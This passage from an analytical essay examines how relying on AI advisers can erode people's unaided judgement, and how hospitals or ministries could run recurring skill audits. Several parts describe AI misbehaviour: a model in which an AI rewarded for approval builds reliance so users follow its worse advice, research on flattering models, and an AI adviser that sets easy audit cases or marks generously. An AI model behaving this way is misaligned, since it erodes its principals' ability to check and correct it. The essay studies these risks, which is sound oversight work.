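In Argentina, however, the people who clearly benefited on the later questions were those with less education. Their test was about a problem for which the AI had already suggested a diagnosis, so they may have remembered an answer they would not have found alone. More educated people were more likely to find it anyway and had less to gain. Among Shen and Tamkin's developers, by contrast, those without AI scored higher on average at every level of coding experience.

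These experiments randomly assigned AI but not prior skill, which is correlated with motivation, schooling and confidence. Most of the subgroups were also small. Wu and colleagues had only 43 people with the more revealing AI before dividing them by ability.

### Pay and effort

Whether people had a reason to try hard also differs between the experiments that found losses and those that did not:

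| Experiments | Extra reward for correct answers? | Unaided result, compared with people without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, three experiments | No | Worse |
| Shen and Tamkin | No | Worse |
| Wu and colleagues, two experiments | Yes | Similar, or fewer correct placements per minute |
| Cruces and colleagues | Yes | Similar or slightly better |
| Contractor and Reyes | Yes, lottery tickets | Better |

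This pattern suggests that some of the losses occurred because people tried less, and that a reward can restore their effort. But the experiments differed in their tasks, participants and AI, and none of them varied the reward. Reduced effort may not explain the Turkish students' losses, since they did worse on an exam, where students usually have some reason to try.

The studies also differed in how they guarded against cheating. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, so for the main study they changed platforms and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues also recruited online, but only asked people not to use other AI. Undetected use in either of their groups could have made the gap they measured between the groups too large or too small.

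### A week later, or after years of use

Most of these experiments tested people within minutes of removing the AI. Contractor and Reyes also tested people after a week, and about three-quarters of the immediate gain, in percentage points, remained. They cite two other experiments that both found gains of 0.41 SD, one in writing cover letters after a day and one in modifying computer code after a week.

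Losses don't consistently disappear or turn into gains after a delay. Liu and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Barcaui (2025) in which undergraduates who had used ChatGPT for coursework still did worse later.

Participants also had little practice with the AI. Those in Liu and colleagues' study used it for a few minutes, and the undergraduates used it for at most 35 minutes. The Turkish school's sessions covered about 15% of the mathematics curriculum in each of three grades, according to *Generative AI can harm learning*, a summary of the study. The developers and undergraduates were learning something new, so their results are more relevant to never-skilling than to deskilling. None of these experiments tested professionals who already knew their work before consulting a chatbot about it every day for years.

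## Must good counsel leave a principal able to decide alone?

Good counsel doesn't have to leave a principal able to decide alone in every task. People can rightly give up a skill when losing it does little harm. But a principal has to be able to notice when an adviser is going wrong and replace it, and for some decisions that requires being able to judge the matter unaided. A withdrawal test can show whether a principal still has that ability, but not whether the principal ever uses it.

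### When the orders come from the adviser

Suppose a transport minister has an obedient AI that recommends which bridges to repair. After some years, the minister can no longer tell a dangerous bridge from a safe one without it. Its obedience then protects the public less than it seems to:

1. The AI does what the minister tells it to do.
2. The minister cannot judge the bridges without the AI, so the minister's instructions repeat its recommendations.
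3. If a recommendation is wrong, the instruction is wrong in the same way.
4. The AI carries out the instruction, so its obedience protects nobody from its mistake.

A gap in the AI's inspection data would be enough to cause this, even if the AI had no bad aims. Obedience still has some value, because the minister can stop the AI once somebody notices the mistake. The argument also assumes that the minister has no other good source of advice, such as engineers who still inspect bridges themselves.

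The mathematician Norbert Wiener made an early version of this argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). Slaveholders wanted slaves who were both intelligent and subservient, he wrote, but nobody can be completely both. He supposed that a clever Greek slave must often have controlled a less intelligent Roman master, and that machines could come to dominate people in a similar way. He also saw that the power to stop a machine is little use to people who lack the information to know when to stop it. He compared this to ataxia, a condition in which patients with healthy muscles cannot stand because they cannot sense the position of their own bodies.

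The minister has lost what the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call real authority. Real authority is effective control over decisions, while formal authority is the right to make them. In their model, a poorly informed principal does best to approve whatever a better-informed subordinate proposes, because the principal might otherwise choose something worse. Approving without checking can therefore be sensible each time, even though it gives the subordinate control.

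The model also measures how much control passes to the subordinate. If the principal understands the options with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*, the subordinate really decides in (1 − *E*) × *e* of cases. Suppose the AI understands 90% of the choices about bridges. If the minister understands 60%, the AI really decides 36% of them. If the minister's share falls to 10%, the AI really decides 81%, although the minister's legal powers are the same. Aghion and Tirole studied the effort principals put into informing themselves, not lost skill, but a minister who has lost the skill would need more effort to understand as much.

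The closest recent argument concerns whole societies. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) warn that politicians may formally keep making decisions while asking AI which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the law is. They add that societies could drift away from human interests even if every AI follows the goals it was given. But they attribute this mainly to economies and states no longer needing people's work and cooperation. That could happen even if officials kept all their skills.

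*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The argument about the minister assumes only one adviser good enough to rely on and one principal who can no longer check its advice.

### What a principal needs the skill for

The most obvious use of an unaided skill is to take over when the aid fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge studied this problem in automated factories and power plants, where operators watch the controls and step in when something goes wrong. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she argued that skills fade without use, so former experts may have only a beginner's skill when they take over. Operators also have to step in when the plant is behaving strangely, which calls for more skill than usual.

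A principal who still matches their pre-AI baseline may not be good enough. If the AI fails during a flood, for example, a minister has to judge damaged bridges under time pressure, which is harder than the routine cases in most tests.

Deciding alone takes knowledge of the current situation as well as skill. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A minister who has not followed a case would also need time to catch up. A withdrawal test that gives the minister a complete file and plenty of time to read it would not detect this problem.

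Supervising an adviser also takes knowledge. If a company installs a computer because human judgement is not good enough, its operators are poorly placed to judge which of the computer's decisions to accept. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Retained skill is a limited safeguard. Even if the minister lost none, the AI could make subtle mistakes that the minister would never have caught. Unaided skill is more useful against gross errors, such as a recommendation to close a sound bridge and leave a cracked one open. Bainbridge suggested that where people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a pace they can follow, even if other methods are more efficient.

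Principals also need some understanding of the work to change advisers. The Finnish accountants who could not name all the features they needed ended up with software that left out a necessary step. A minister choosing between two AIs could compare their records, but would have to know what a good record looks like. The minister could ask the current AI to make the comparison. But even an obedient AI could miss the same things when assessing its rivals that it misses when advising on bridges.

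### Which skills can people give up?

Few people worry that they do less long division than their grandparents did. Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues (2026) argue in *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* that calculators freed mathematicians to concentrate on harder problems, and that AI will do the same for doctors. They think deskilling becomes a real concern only when AI does a medical task entirely by itself.

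The colonoscopy and radiology studies give some reason to doubt that last claim, because people can change how they search even when an aid only assists them. Oettl and colleagues support their view with the study of radiology residents scoring chest X-rays, but that study did not test the residents without AI afterwards.

Doing sums by hand is still a good example of a skill that people could safely lose, because a calculator is almost always right and someone with a rough idea of the answer can notice a typing mistake. With a calculator, people also choose which sum to do. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI differs here, because it can increasingly decide when and how to use the mathematics as well. Oettl and colleagues themselves say that overseeing medical AI will require deep medical knowledge. If doctors can gain that knowledge only by doing the work, they need to keep doing some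 of it to oversee the AI.

Surgery is a harder case because opening the abdomen once saved lives. The surgeon Nabil Chehade came to think younger colleagues could do without this skill, but patients who had complications before the technology caught up may still have needed it. Tanner gives only Chehade's recollection, without figures on how patients fared.

Even so, Chehade's example shows that keeping every old skill would be a mistake. The younger surgeons lost one way of reaching an organ, but they still decide whether to operate and can see when an operation is going badly. The minister, by contrast, can no longer tell whether the advice is any good.

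A minister may still have to manage without the AI, even if better backup systems make outages very rare. The AI can be wrong, and its owner can withdraw or change it. Managers replaced the Finnish program even though it had never broken down.

Giving up a skill can also affect other people. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and workers to stop investing in skills they think AI will soon take over. Riva and colleagues cite a formal model in which accurate AI advice leads people to put less effort into learning, until the general knowledge everyone uses declines. This decline is theoretical and researchers have not observed it, but if every engineer gave up inspecting bridges, the minister would have nobody else to ask.

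A stronger objection is that patients and citizens care about the final decision, not about who could have made it alone. A person who checks an AI can make its results worse. Suppose the minister faces yes-or-no decisions on which the AI is right 95% of the time. The minister catches 60% of its mistakes but also wrongly overrules a share *f* of its correct advice. Then

share of right decisions = 0.95 × (1 − *f*) + 0.05 × 0.60.

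If *f* is 2%, the result is about 96%, slightly better than the AI alone. If *f* is 5%, it is about 93%, which is worse. The minister improves on the AI only if *f* is below 3.2%. For an AI that is right 99% of the time, the limit drops to 0.6%.

Experiments suggest this is a real problem. Riva and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks. Working together tended to help when the people were already better than the AI. The meta-analysis shows that human-AI teams do not outperform both on average, although Oettl and colleagues cite a review that found they did.

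The objection is a good reason not to make people check everything, but it is weaker when some mistakes are much worse than others. With *f* at 5%, the minister catches three of the AI's mistakes in every 100 decisions and makes almost five new ones. Checking is still worthwhile if the three mistakes would have left dangerous bridges open and the new ones are needless repairs.

Practice also takes time. Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or use a simulator if that is impractical. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get little practice otherwise. An hour of practice a week is 2.5% of a 40-hour week, which is a lot of time for a skill that a minister may never need.

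Riva and colleagues propose choosing which skills to keep by how important they are and how much harm their loss would do when the system fails. By that standard, the minister could forget how to calculate the load on a bridge but should still know what makes a bridge dangerous. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) describes research showing that managers may hold back from delegating decisions to an AI even when it is more accurate, because staff would then have less reason to develop their own judgement.

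### Having judgement and using it

The ability to decide alone does not guarantee good decisions with the AI on, and people who lack it can sometimes manage well. Four ministers could receive the same advice and handle it differently:

| Result without the AI | What the minister does with its advice | If the AI overlooks a dangerous bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Reads it and questions doubtful cases | The minister may well notice |
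| Passes | Approves everything unread | The minister misses it, despite being able to spot it |
| Fails | Pays independent engineers to check a sample, and replaces advisers that do badly | The engineers may notice |
| Fails | Approves everything unread | Nobody notices until the bridge fails |

The minister in the second row resembles the British breast-screening readers who, when using AI, missed cancers they had found without it six weeks earlier. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) describes an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues with a similar result. People who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than those who stayed engaged with the reasoning.

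A formal model shows how large the gap can be between what people can do and what they do. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, imagines an AI that can only give advice. A person follows it in a share *ε* of decisions and otherwise does what they would have done alone. Each message changes that share:

new *ε* = (1 − *δ*) × *ε* + *η* × (1 − *ε*).

Here *η* is how strongly the message builds reliance, and *δ* is how quickly reliance fades. Oberman assumes that the AI is rewarded for approval and that people who rely on it more approve of it more. Building reliance therefore increases its reward. By contrast, the minister's AI can give harmful advice without any such incentive.

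In Oberman's simplest example, a person acting alone always chooses the better of two options, but the AI recommends the worse one. With *η* at 0.01, no fading and a long relationship, Oberman's formulas imply that the AI gains from building reliance for 64 messages. By then the person follows its advice, and so chooses wrongly, 47% of the time. A withdrawal test would not detect this, because the person still always chooses correctly when alone.

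Habit and lost skill also need different remedies. In the same example, resetting the AI's memory and the person's reliance every 15 rounds removes the incentive to build reliance, but resetting them every 16 rounds does not. Oberman leaves loss of skill out of the model and notes that these resets would not prevent it.

Sometimes the minister has the skill but not the opportunity to use it. A minister with 200 recommendations to sign by noon could pass any test of skill and still be unable to check them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists what a reviewer needs: usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene and a way to change the outcome. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) warns that without these, approval may become a formality, and people may take the blame for results they could not really control.

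The minister in the third row manages without the skill, as patients do when they choose a good doctor. Niccolò Machiavelli thought that rulers could not do this for long. In *The Prince*, his sixteenth-century book of advice to rulers, he argues that an unwise prince will not take good advice unless he happens to hand everything to one very prudent person, who would soon take the state from him. If he had several advisers, he could not reconcile their advice.

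Machiavelli was too pessimistic about people who can check results. The minister can count the bridges that fail after an adviser calls them safe. But such records are less useful when failures are rare or come years later, and people may then choose advisers for the wrong reasons. Riva and colleagues cite research in which AI models endorsed what users had done about 50% more often than other people did, and users trusted the more flattering models more. In another experiment they describe, a somewhat flattering AI still improved people's accuracy, and making it more flattering made it seem less useful.

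The third minister must also recognise when to ask for help. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate. A second opinion must also be independent. Two AIs built on the same model may share weaknesses, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out, so their agreement may mean little.

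Good counsel requires sound advice and a principal who can judge it, does judge it, and is free to go elsewhere. A withdrawal test measures only the principal's ability to judge the matter without the adviser. That ability is most valuable when no independent person can check the advice and its results take years to appear.

### Judgements without an answer key

Most withdrawal studies have used tasks with right answers, such as solving fractions or holding an altitude. The minister also has to choose whether to first repair a busy city bridge or the only bridge to a small village, and even a perfect inspection of both would not settle that choice.

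Some of the evidence probably applies here. Bainbridge argued that people develop working knowledge only by using it and seeing how well it works. A minister who stops weighing such choices could get slower at it, or forget to ask who would be cut off. The pilots who flew well by hand but lost track of their route are another reason to worry about mental skills, though they had a correct route to follow.

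A pilot sees an error within seconds, but a minister may wait ten years to see the effects of a decision, mixed with the effects of many others. Ministers may therefore have developed less skill to lose, and any loss would be harder to notice. The results on polyp detection and fractions cannot show which of these two effects matters more.

A test can still score parts of the decision. The minister can be right or wrong about how many people use each bridge, how long the detour would be and what a repair will cost. The test can also record whether the minister thinks of the people who need the village bridge to reach a hospital. It is much harder to score how the minister weighs their needs against those of city commuters, and an audit has to approach that differently.

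A change in priorities is also harder to interpret than a fall in accuracy. If the minister favours villages more after five years with the AI, the AI may have given good arguments that the minister now understands and accepts, or the minister may have absorbed its leanings without thinking about them. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that AI suggestions can influence the opinions people express even when they keep final approval. A minister tested with the AI off could therefore still give the AI's answer. Oberman's model does not cover this problem either, since it leaves changes in what people want to future work.

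The comparison with calculators is weakest when a minister takes priorities from an AI. Someone using a calculator has already decided what to work out, but the minister has let the AI choose what to aim for. Even if the AI reasoned better about fairness than the minister, the minister would still have to defend the decision to the villagers.

Researchers could measure this kind of influence without deciding whose values are right. They could randomly give some officials an AI whose advice favours villages and others one whose advice favours cities, then remove both. If the two groups still set different priorities a month later, the advice has shaped their judgement. Asking the officials to answer the best objection to their choice would help show whether they had also learned the reasons for it.

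## How can a principal run the test as a recurring audit?

American airlines already test their pilots at fixed intervals, partly with the automation off. Hospitals and ministries could adapt this practice for people who take advice from an AI. The hardest problem is that one person rarely handles enough unaided cases for a modest loss of skill to show.

### Rules and advice for airlines

The US Federal Aviation Administration requires airline captains to have passed a proficiency check, a flying test in an aircraft or simulator, within the past 12 months. They must also have had either a check or a simulator course within the past six months. For other pilots, the intervals are 24 and 12 months, and simulator courses can satisfy both requirements, so a copilot could in principle go years without a check.

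A pilot who fails the check cannot fly for the airline again until they pass. During the check, the examiner can give extra training and let the pilot repeat a failed manoeuvre. An organisation that copies this system to measure skill should keep the score from the first attempt, because nobody coaches a pilot when the automation fails in flight.

The checks are only partly withdrawal tests. Pilots fly some manoeuvres by hand, such as an instrument approach with a simulated engine failure. Their training also covers hand flying with unreliable airspeed readings, the failure that the Air France crew faced. Another rule requires three take-offs and landings within 90 days, but it does not specify how much of each the pilot must fly by hand.

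Beyond these rules, the FAA can only advise. It urged airlines to keep up manual flying skills in a safety alert, *SAFO 17007* (2017). It then asked airlines how they had applied the alert, because it expected pilots to get fewer chances to practise, according to its *Survey of Industry's Response to Safety Alert for Operators (SAFO) 17007* (2021).

The FAA later gave fuller guidance in *Flightpath Management* (2022), which has no legal force. It recommends that airlines encourage hand flying on ordinary flights and regularly evaluate how well pilots do it. It advises against quotas, such as ten hours of hand flying a month, unless validated evidence supports them.

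The guidance also warns that pilots know many of the required exercises so well that the results may not reflect their underlying skill. It suggests adding unexpected ones, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out without a flight director, automatic thrust or directions from air traffic control.

The US Navy took a different precaution when it resumed teaching navigation by the stars. Lessons can rebuild the skill, but the Navy needs later tests to know whether its officers have kept it.

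### What hospitals have tried

Diaz reported in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (October 2026) that hospitals were adopting safeguards to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgement. For example, the Brooklyn Hospital Center in New York requires staff to be able to do a task without an AI tool before using the tool for it, according to DistilINFO's trade article *Hospitals Fight AI Over-Reliance With Foundational Skills Rule*.

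That condition for using AI is one hospital's policy, and it applies only at the start. Someone who meets it then may not meet it two years later. But if the hospital recorded how well each person did, it would have the baseline that most studies of deskilling lack.

Banner Health, another American hospital system, focuses on trainees. It scrutinises every AI tool before they can use it, according to *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026).

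*Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?*, a news article from the Association of American Medical Colleges, describes a lecturer who has tried a smaller measure, sometimes having students solve problems with their laptops closed. In the same article, Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, suggests that AI tools could periodically test or coach their users. He cites pilots, who he says must pass a simulator test every six months. The actual rule is looser, since even captains can alternate tests with courses.

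Many specialists would accept more formal requirements. Marchi and Corbetta (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, surveyed 118 doctors in ten countries who perform lung procedures. They found that 84% saw a need for training sessions without AI, 78% thought hospitals should monitor performance over time after introducing AI, and 70% supported formal rules, including a minimum number of unaided procedures.

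These are opinions about a technology that few of the doctors' hospitals had adopted widely. Marchi and Corbetta also justify minimum numbers by saying that the FAA mandates minimum hours of manual flying. But the FAA advises against such quotas without good evidence, so aviation is a better precedent for testing people's skills than for requiring minimum hours of practice.

### A protocol

Trattner has proposed a detailed procedure for measuring what people retain after using AI. It is a research design for studying how people check factual claims, and Trattner says its categories and thresholds still need validation. The steps below adapt it for an employer and add lessons from aviation and medicine.

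1. Choose the decisions that matter. Eric Poon of Duke Health asked "what are the skills that we need to retain?", as Tanner reports, and an audit has to start with an answer. Good candidates are decisions where a wrong or missing AI could do serious harm before anyone else noticed. The test should then cover the whole decision. The FAA points out that a pilot who hand-flies only the last few miles of an approach shows little about planning it or coping with changes on the way.

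2. Record a baseline before adopting the AI, with the same kinds of case and the same conditions as the later tests. Trattner recommends specifying which other resources people may use. This has become harder, because an ordinary web search may return an answer written by AI. The tester should also record which version of the AI people use between tests, since an update can change what they practise.

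3. Pick the unaided cases at random. If staff choose them, they may pick easy ones, or switch the AI off only on quiet days. A lottery run by someone outside the team prevents this.

4. Keep a safety net. The person records a decision without the AI, and the AI's answer appears before anyone acts on it. Alternatively, a colleague who has the AI reviews the case. Since people may search less carefully when they expect help, the audit should include some past cases with no help to follow.

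5. Score blind. The scorers should not know who made a decision, in which year, or whether the AI was on.

6. Compare the result with a margin fixed in advance, using the non-inferiority test described earlier. The people who set the margin should be those who answer for the harm, such as a hospital's medical director, and not the department that bought the AI.

7. Retest after a few weeks of unaided work if the score falls, to tell a passing dip from a lasting loss.

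8. Decide beforehand what each result will trigger. Otherwise managers who like the AI can explain away a bad score, and those who dislike it can seize on a chance fall.

A hospital might agree on these responses before it sees any scores:

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| The test rules out a serious loss | Keep to the normal schedule |
| The test has too few cases to tell | Add cases, and do not count it as a pass |
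| The test shows a serious loss | Arrange a second reader for unaided work, and retest after a few weeks |
| The retest confirms the loss | Schedule regular unaided practice, and review how the AI presents its advice |

The hospital should be cautious about copying the airlines' rule that a pilot who fails stops flying. A radiologist who reads poorly alone may still read well with AI, and suspending that radiologist would only make patients wait longer for scans. But if the radiologist keeps working, the hospital would need someone else who could take over when the AI failed.

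### What 100 cases can show about one person

Suppose a doctor finds adenomas in 28 of 100 unaided colonoscopies. The margin of error on that rate is

margin = 1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*] = 1.96 × √(0.28 × 0.72 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.088,

where *p* is the detection rate and *n* the number of cases. That is about nine points either way, so the doctor's true rate could plausibly be anything from 19% to 37%.

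That range is too wide to reveal a six-point fall like the one in Poland. Even if the hospital knew the doctor's old rate exactly, a true fall from 28% to 22% would produce a significant result only about one time in four. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the doctor's rate would have to fall to about 16%.

In practice the baseline has its own margin of error, which makes changes harder to measure:

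| Unaided cases in each period | Margin on one rate, in points | Margin on the change, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 12 |
| 400 | 4 | 6 |
| 900 | 3 | 4 |
| 1,600 | 2 | 3 |

Twenty doctors with 20 cases each would supply 400 cases, though the similarity between each doctor's cases can widen the margin of error. The pooled result describes the department, so it can hide one doctor's decline. If one of the twenty lost 20 points and the others stayed the same, the average would fall by one point.

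Pooling one doctor's results over several years measures that doctor individually. But at 100 unaided cases a year, reaching 400 takes four years, and by then the doctor may have worked with several versions of the AI. A running total like the one in the Japanese colonoscopy study lets the hospital use each case as it arrives, so it could notice a very large fall in the doctor's performance early.

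Choosing different cases can help more than adding more cases. Most patients in an ordinary clinic have no growth to miss, so their results are a poor measure of the doctor's skill. Suppose the doctor watches recordings of 100 colonoscopies in which experts have confirmed a growth, and finds the growth in 80. If the detection rate in the clinic fell from 28% to 22% entirely because of missed growths, the same proportional loss would lower the score on the recordings from 80% to about 63%.

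With a baseline from another 100 equally difficult recordings, the hospital would have roughly a 77% chance of detecting that 17-point fall. The tester would have to mix in normal recordings, or the doctor would soon learn that every recording contained something to find. Recordings can't test how well the doctor moves the camera to bring the whole bowel wall into view. This method suits radiology better, since radiologists normally work from stored images.

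Repeated testing also produces false alarms. At the usual significance level, a person whose skill never changes has a 2.5% chance of an apparently significant fall in any one test, and about a 22% chance of at least one in ten yearly tests. In a department of 20 such people, yearly testing would produce a false alarm about every two years. One bad result is therefore a better reason to retest someone than to discipline them.

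### How often to test

How quickly people lose an unused skill depends on the skill. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues combined 189 results from 53 articles in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (1998). The longer people went without practice, the more they lost. After more than a year, the average loss was about 1.4 standard deviations, which would put a typical person below about 92% of people who had no break. People lost more on mental tasks than on physical ones.

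That review studied people who had stopped using a skill. A radiologist with AI still looks at scans every day, so the skill may fade much more slowly, or only in part. A minister who signs the AI's recommendations without reading them is more like the people in the review.

Later studies give some idea of how soon a change could appear or fade. The fall in Poland, whatever its cause, showed within three months. The students who kept planning flights with a slide rule got worse mainly in the first two weeks. The radiologists' dip on chest CT had disappeared after three months without AI.

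The hospital could reasonably run the first retest about three months after adoption and then retest every six to 12 months, the interval used for airline captains. The evidence does not settle the exact interval, so the hospital should shorten it where an unnoticed loss would do more harm. If losses begin at random times and each test is large enough to detect them, a loss goes unnoticed for six months on average with yearly tests and about six weeks with quarterly tests.

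More frequent testing, however, divides the same cases among more tests, so each test is less precise. If a doctor does 400 unaided cases a year, a single test using all of them has a four-point margin, and splitting them into four tests widens the margin to nine points. The hospital could check each quarter for a very large fall in performance and use the full year's cases to look for a smaller fall.

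Each test gives staff practice, which is useful if the aim is to keep them competent, but it means that frequently tested staff may do better than untested colleagues. Testing a random half of the staff each year would show how people do after a longer gap.

### Scoring judgement

When a decision has no correct answer to check it against, an auditor can still score the predictions behind it. Before choosing which bridge to repair, an official could write down the probability that the work will cost less than £5 million, or that a detour will add more than 20 minutes to the average journey.

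The usual measure for such forecasts is the Brier score, which Trattner recommends for scoring how sure people are of their answers. It is the average of

(*p* − *y*)²,

where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. An official who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Always saying 50% gives a score of 0.25.

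People have to give an actual probability. Trattner notes that a slider running from "guessing" to "certain" does not produce one, even if the software converts its position into a number. The audit should also report how often people were right, because the Brier score combines accuracy with how well people judged their own uncertainty.

Auditing forecasting skill also requires many forecasts. An official who always says 80% and is right 80% of the time has an average score of 0.16. If the official keeps saying 80% but is later right only 70% of the time, the score worsens to 0.22. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, the audit would need about 290 forecasts from before the AI and 290 from after it. The official would need to forecast outcomes that will be known within months, such as tender prices and inspection results. The forecasts should preferably cover separate projects,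 since one delay can make several forecasts about the same project wrong.

Past cases give quicker results. The tester can remove names, dates and anything added after the original decision from an old file, then give it to an official and ask what to do. The official must not have worked on the case or read about it.

Outcomes can mislead, though, because a dangerous bridge may stand for another ten years even if closing it would have been right. The condition engineers recorded when they later took a bridge apart is a better answer key than whether it fell.

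For choices that depend on priorities, a panel can judge the official's reasoning. Its members would read decisions made before the AI arrived, decisions made with it, and decisions made without it during the audit, all unlabeled and in random order. They could score whether the official considered the realistic options, found out who would be affected and gave reasons that fit the facts. Including old decisions in every round also guards against changes in the panel's standards, because members judge old and new decisions together.

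Blinding a panel is hard when an AI has helped write some of the documents. Having every official fill in the same short form in notes would hide some of the differences. The panel should also include people who don't use the same AI, since those who do may prefer reasoning that resembles its advice. If members often disagree about the same decision, small changes in the average score mean little.

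The panel shouldn't mark an official down merely for favouring villages over cities. It can check for consistency by presenting the same problem twice, several months apart, with the place names and irrelevant details changed. An official who gives opposite answers and can't explain why may have lost a clear sense of what to aim for, or may never have had one, and the panel can only tell which if it has a baseline.

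### Harm to patients on unaided days

Switching off useful software for an audit can harm patients. If a hospital got the average benefit found in the 44 trials described earlier, every 100 colonoscopies done without the software would leave about eight patients with missed growths that it would have helped doctors find. Most of those growths would be small, but the patients would bear the risk of a test that mainly benefits others.

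Trattner concludes that testers should use simulations or past cases rather than withhold assistance in real high-stakes decisions where people would normally be entitled to use it. This is a good default. It means that a hospital where the software is already part of normal care should not hold unaided days unless the safety net gives patients the same protection.

A radiologist reading a CT scan can record an opinion before the AI's marks appear a minute later, and the patient loses almost nothing. Colonoscopy is harder, because software that reviews a recording after the examination may find a growth that the patient has to come back to have removed. A colleague could instead watch the marks on a separate screen during the examination and speak up once the endoscopist has moved past a marked spot. The endoscopist would know the colleague was there, so the result might still understate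 how carefully they would search alone.

Some hospitals have the software in only some of their rooms, so they can test staff in the other rooms without withdrawing it. Outages also show how people cope without the software, but staff may postpone difficult cases until it returns, which makes the results hard to compare with a baseline.

### Practising for the test, and trying harder

People who know a test is coming will prepare for it. If they prepare by reading scans without AI, the audit has done some good, but it is a problem if they learn the test and not the skill. That may be why practising instrument failures at their airline did not help the Boeing 747 pilots in the simulator.

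New cases in every round make it harder to rehearse for the test, as do unexpected problems. For example, a test for a minister could include an inspection report with a missing page or a cost estimate for the wrong bridge, with no hint that anything is wrong. The tester should keep the cases secret and use each one only once.

Even without preparation, people may concentrate harder when they know someone is watching. A good score then shows what they can do at their best, which may be more than they would do if the AI failed on a busy day. If the baseline was observed in the same way, the extra effort should affect both scores and partly cancel out. But comparing a closely watched retest with old routine records could hide a real loss.

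Spreading the unaided cases across the year also helps, because few people can keep up an exceptional effort for that long. A hospital can tell its staff that a small random share of their cases will come without AI, but not which ones until they open them. It should also explain how the audit works, because staff who discover a secret test may stop cooperating with it.

### Cost

If a scan takes ten minutes to read, 100 extra scans take about 17 hours, or 1% of a 1,700-hour working year. Using live cases with a delayed AI check adds less work, because someone has to read those scans anyway. Panels take more time: three people who each spend half an hour per decision on 50 decisions use 75 person-hours.

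A small organisation, such as a clinic, could share the cost of building a set of test cases with others that do the same work. Sharing would also provide a larger sample than one clinic could, and clinics that hadn't yet adopted the AI could serve as controls. A principal who can't afford any of this might still test the one or two kinds of decision where a mistake would be worst, since spreading the same effort over ten would leave too few cases to learn much about any of them.

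### When the adviser runs the audit

An AI adviser should not control the result of the audit, even though it could easily run the whole thing. It has the old cases, can write new ones and could mark the answers in seconds, but the result helps the principal decide whether people can safely go on relying on the adviser. Wachter's proposal that AI tools test their users is sensible for practice, because frequent exercises with quick feedback help people learn.

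An AI that sets and marks the test can make it unreliable without being dishonest. If it overlooks a kind of crack in bridges, it will also leave that crack out of the answer key and mark down an official who notices it. An AI trained to please its users may also set easy cases or mark generously, and its supplier has a financial reason to prefer a test that customers pass.

The principal can still have the AI retrieve files and remove names, with a person checking samples. Someone independent of the supplier and the department should draw the cases, hold the answer key and score the results. For a ministry, that might be engineers from another country's highways agency, or a national audit office that does not get advice from the same AI.
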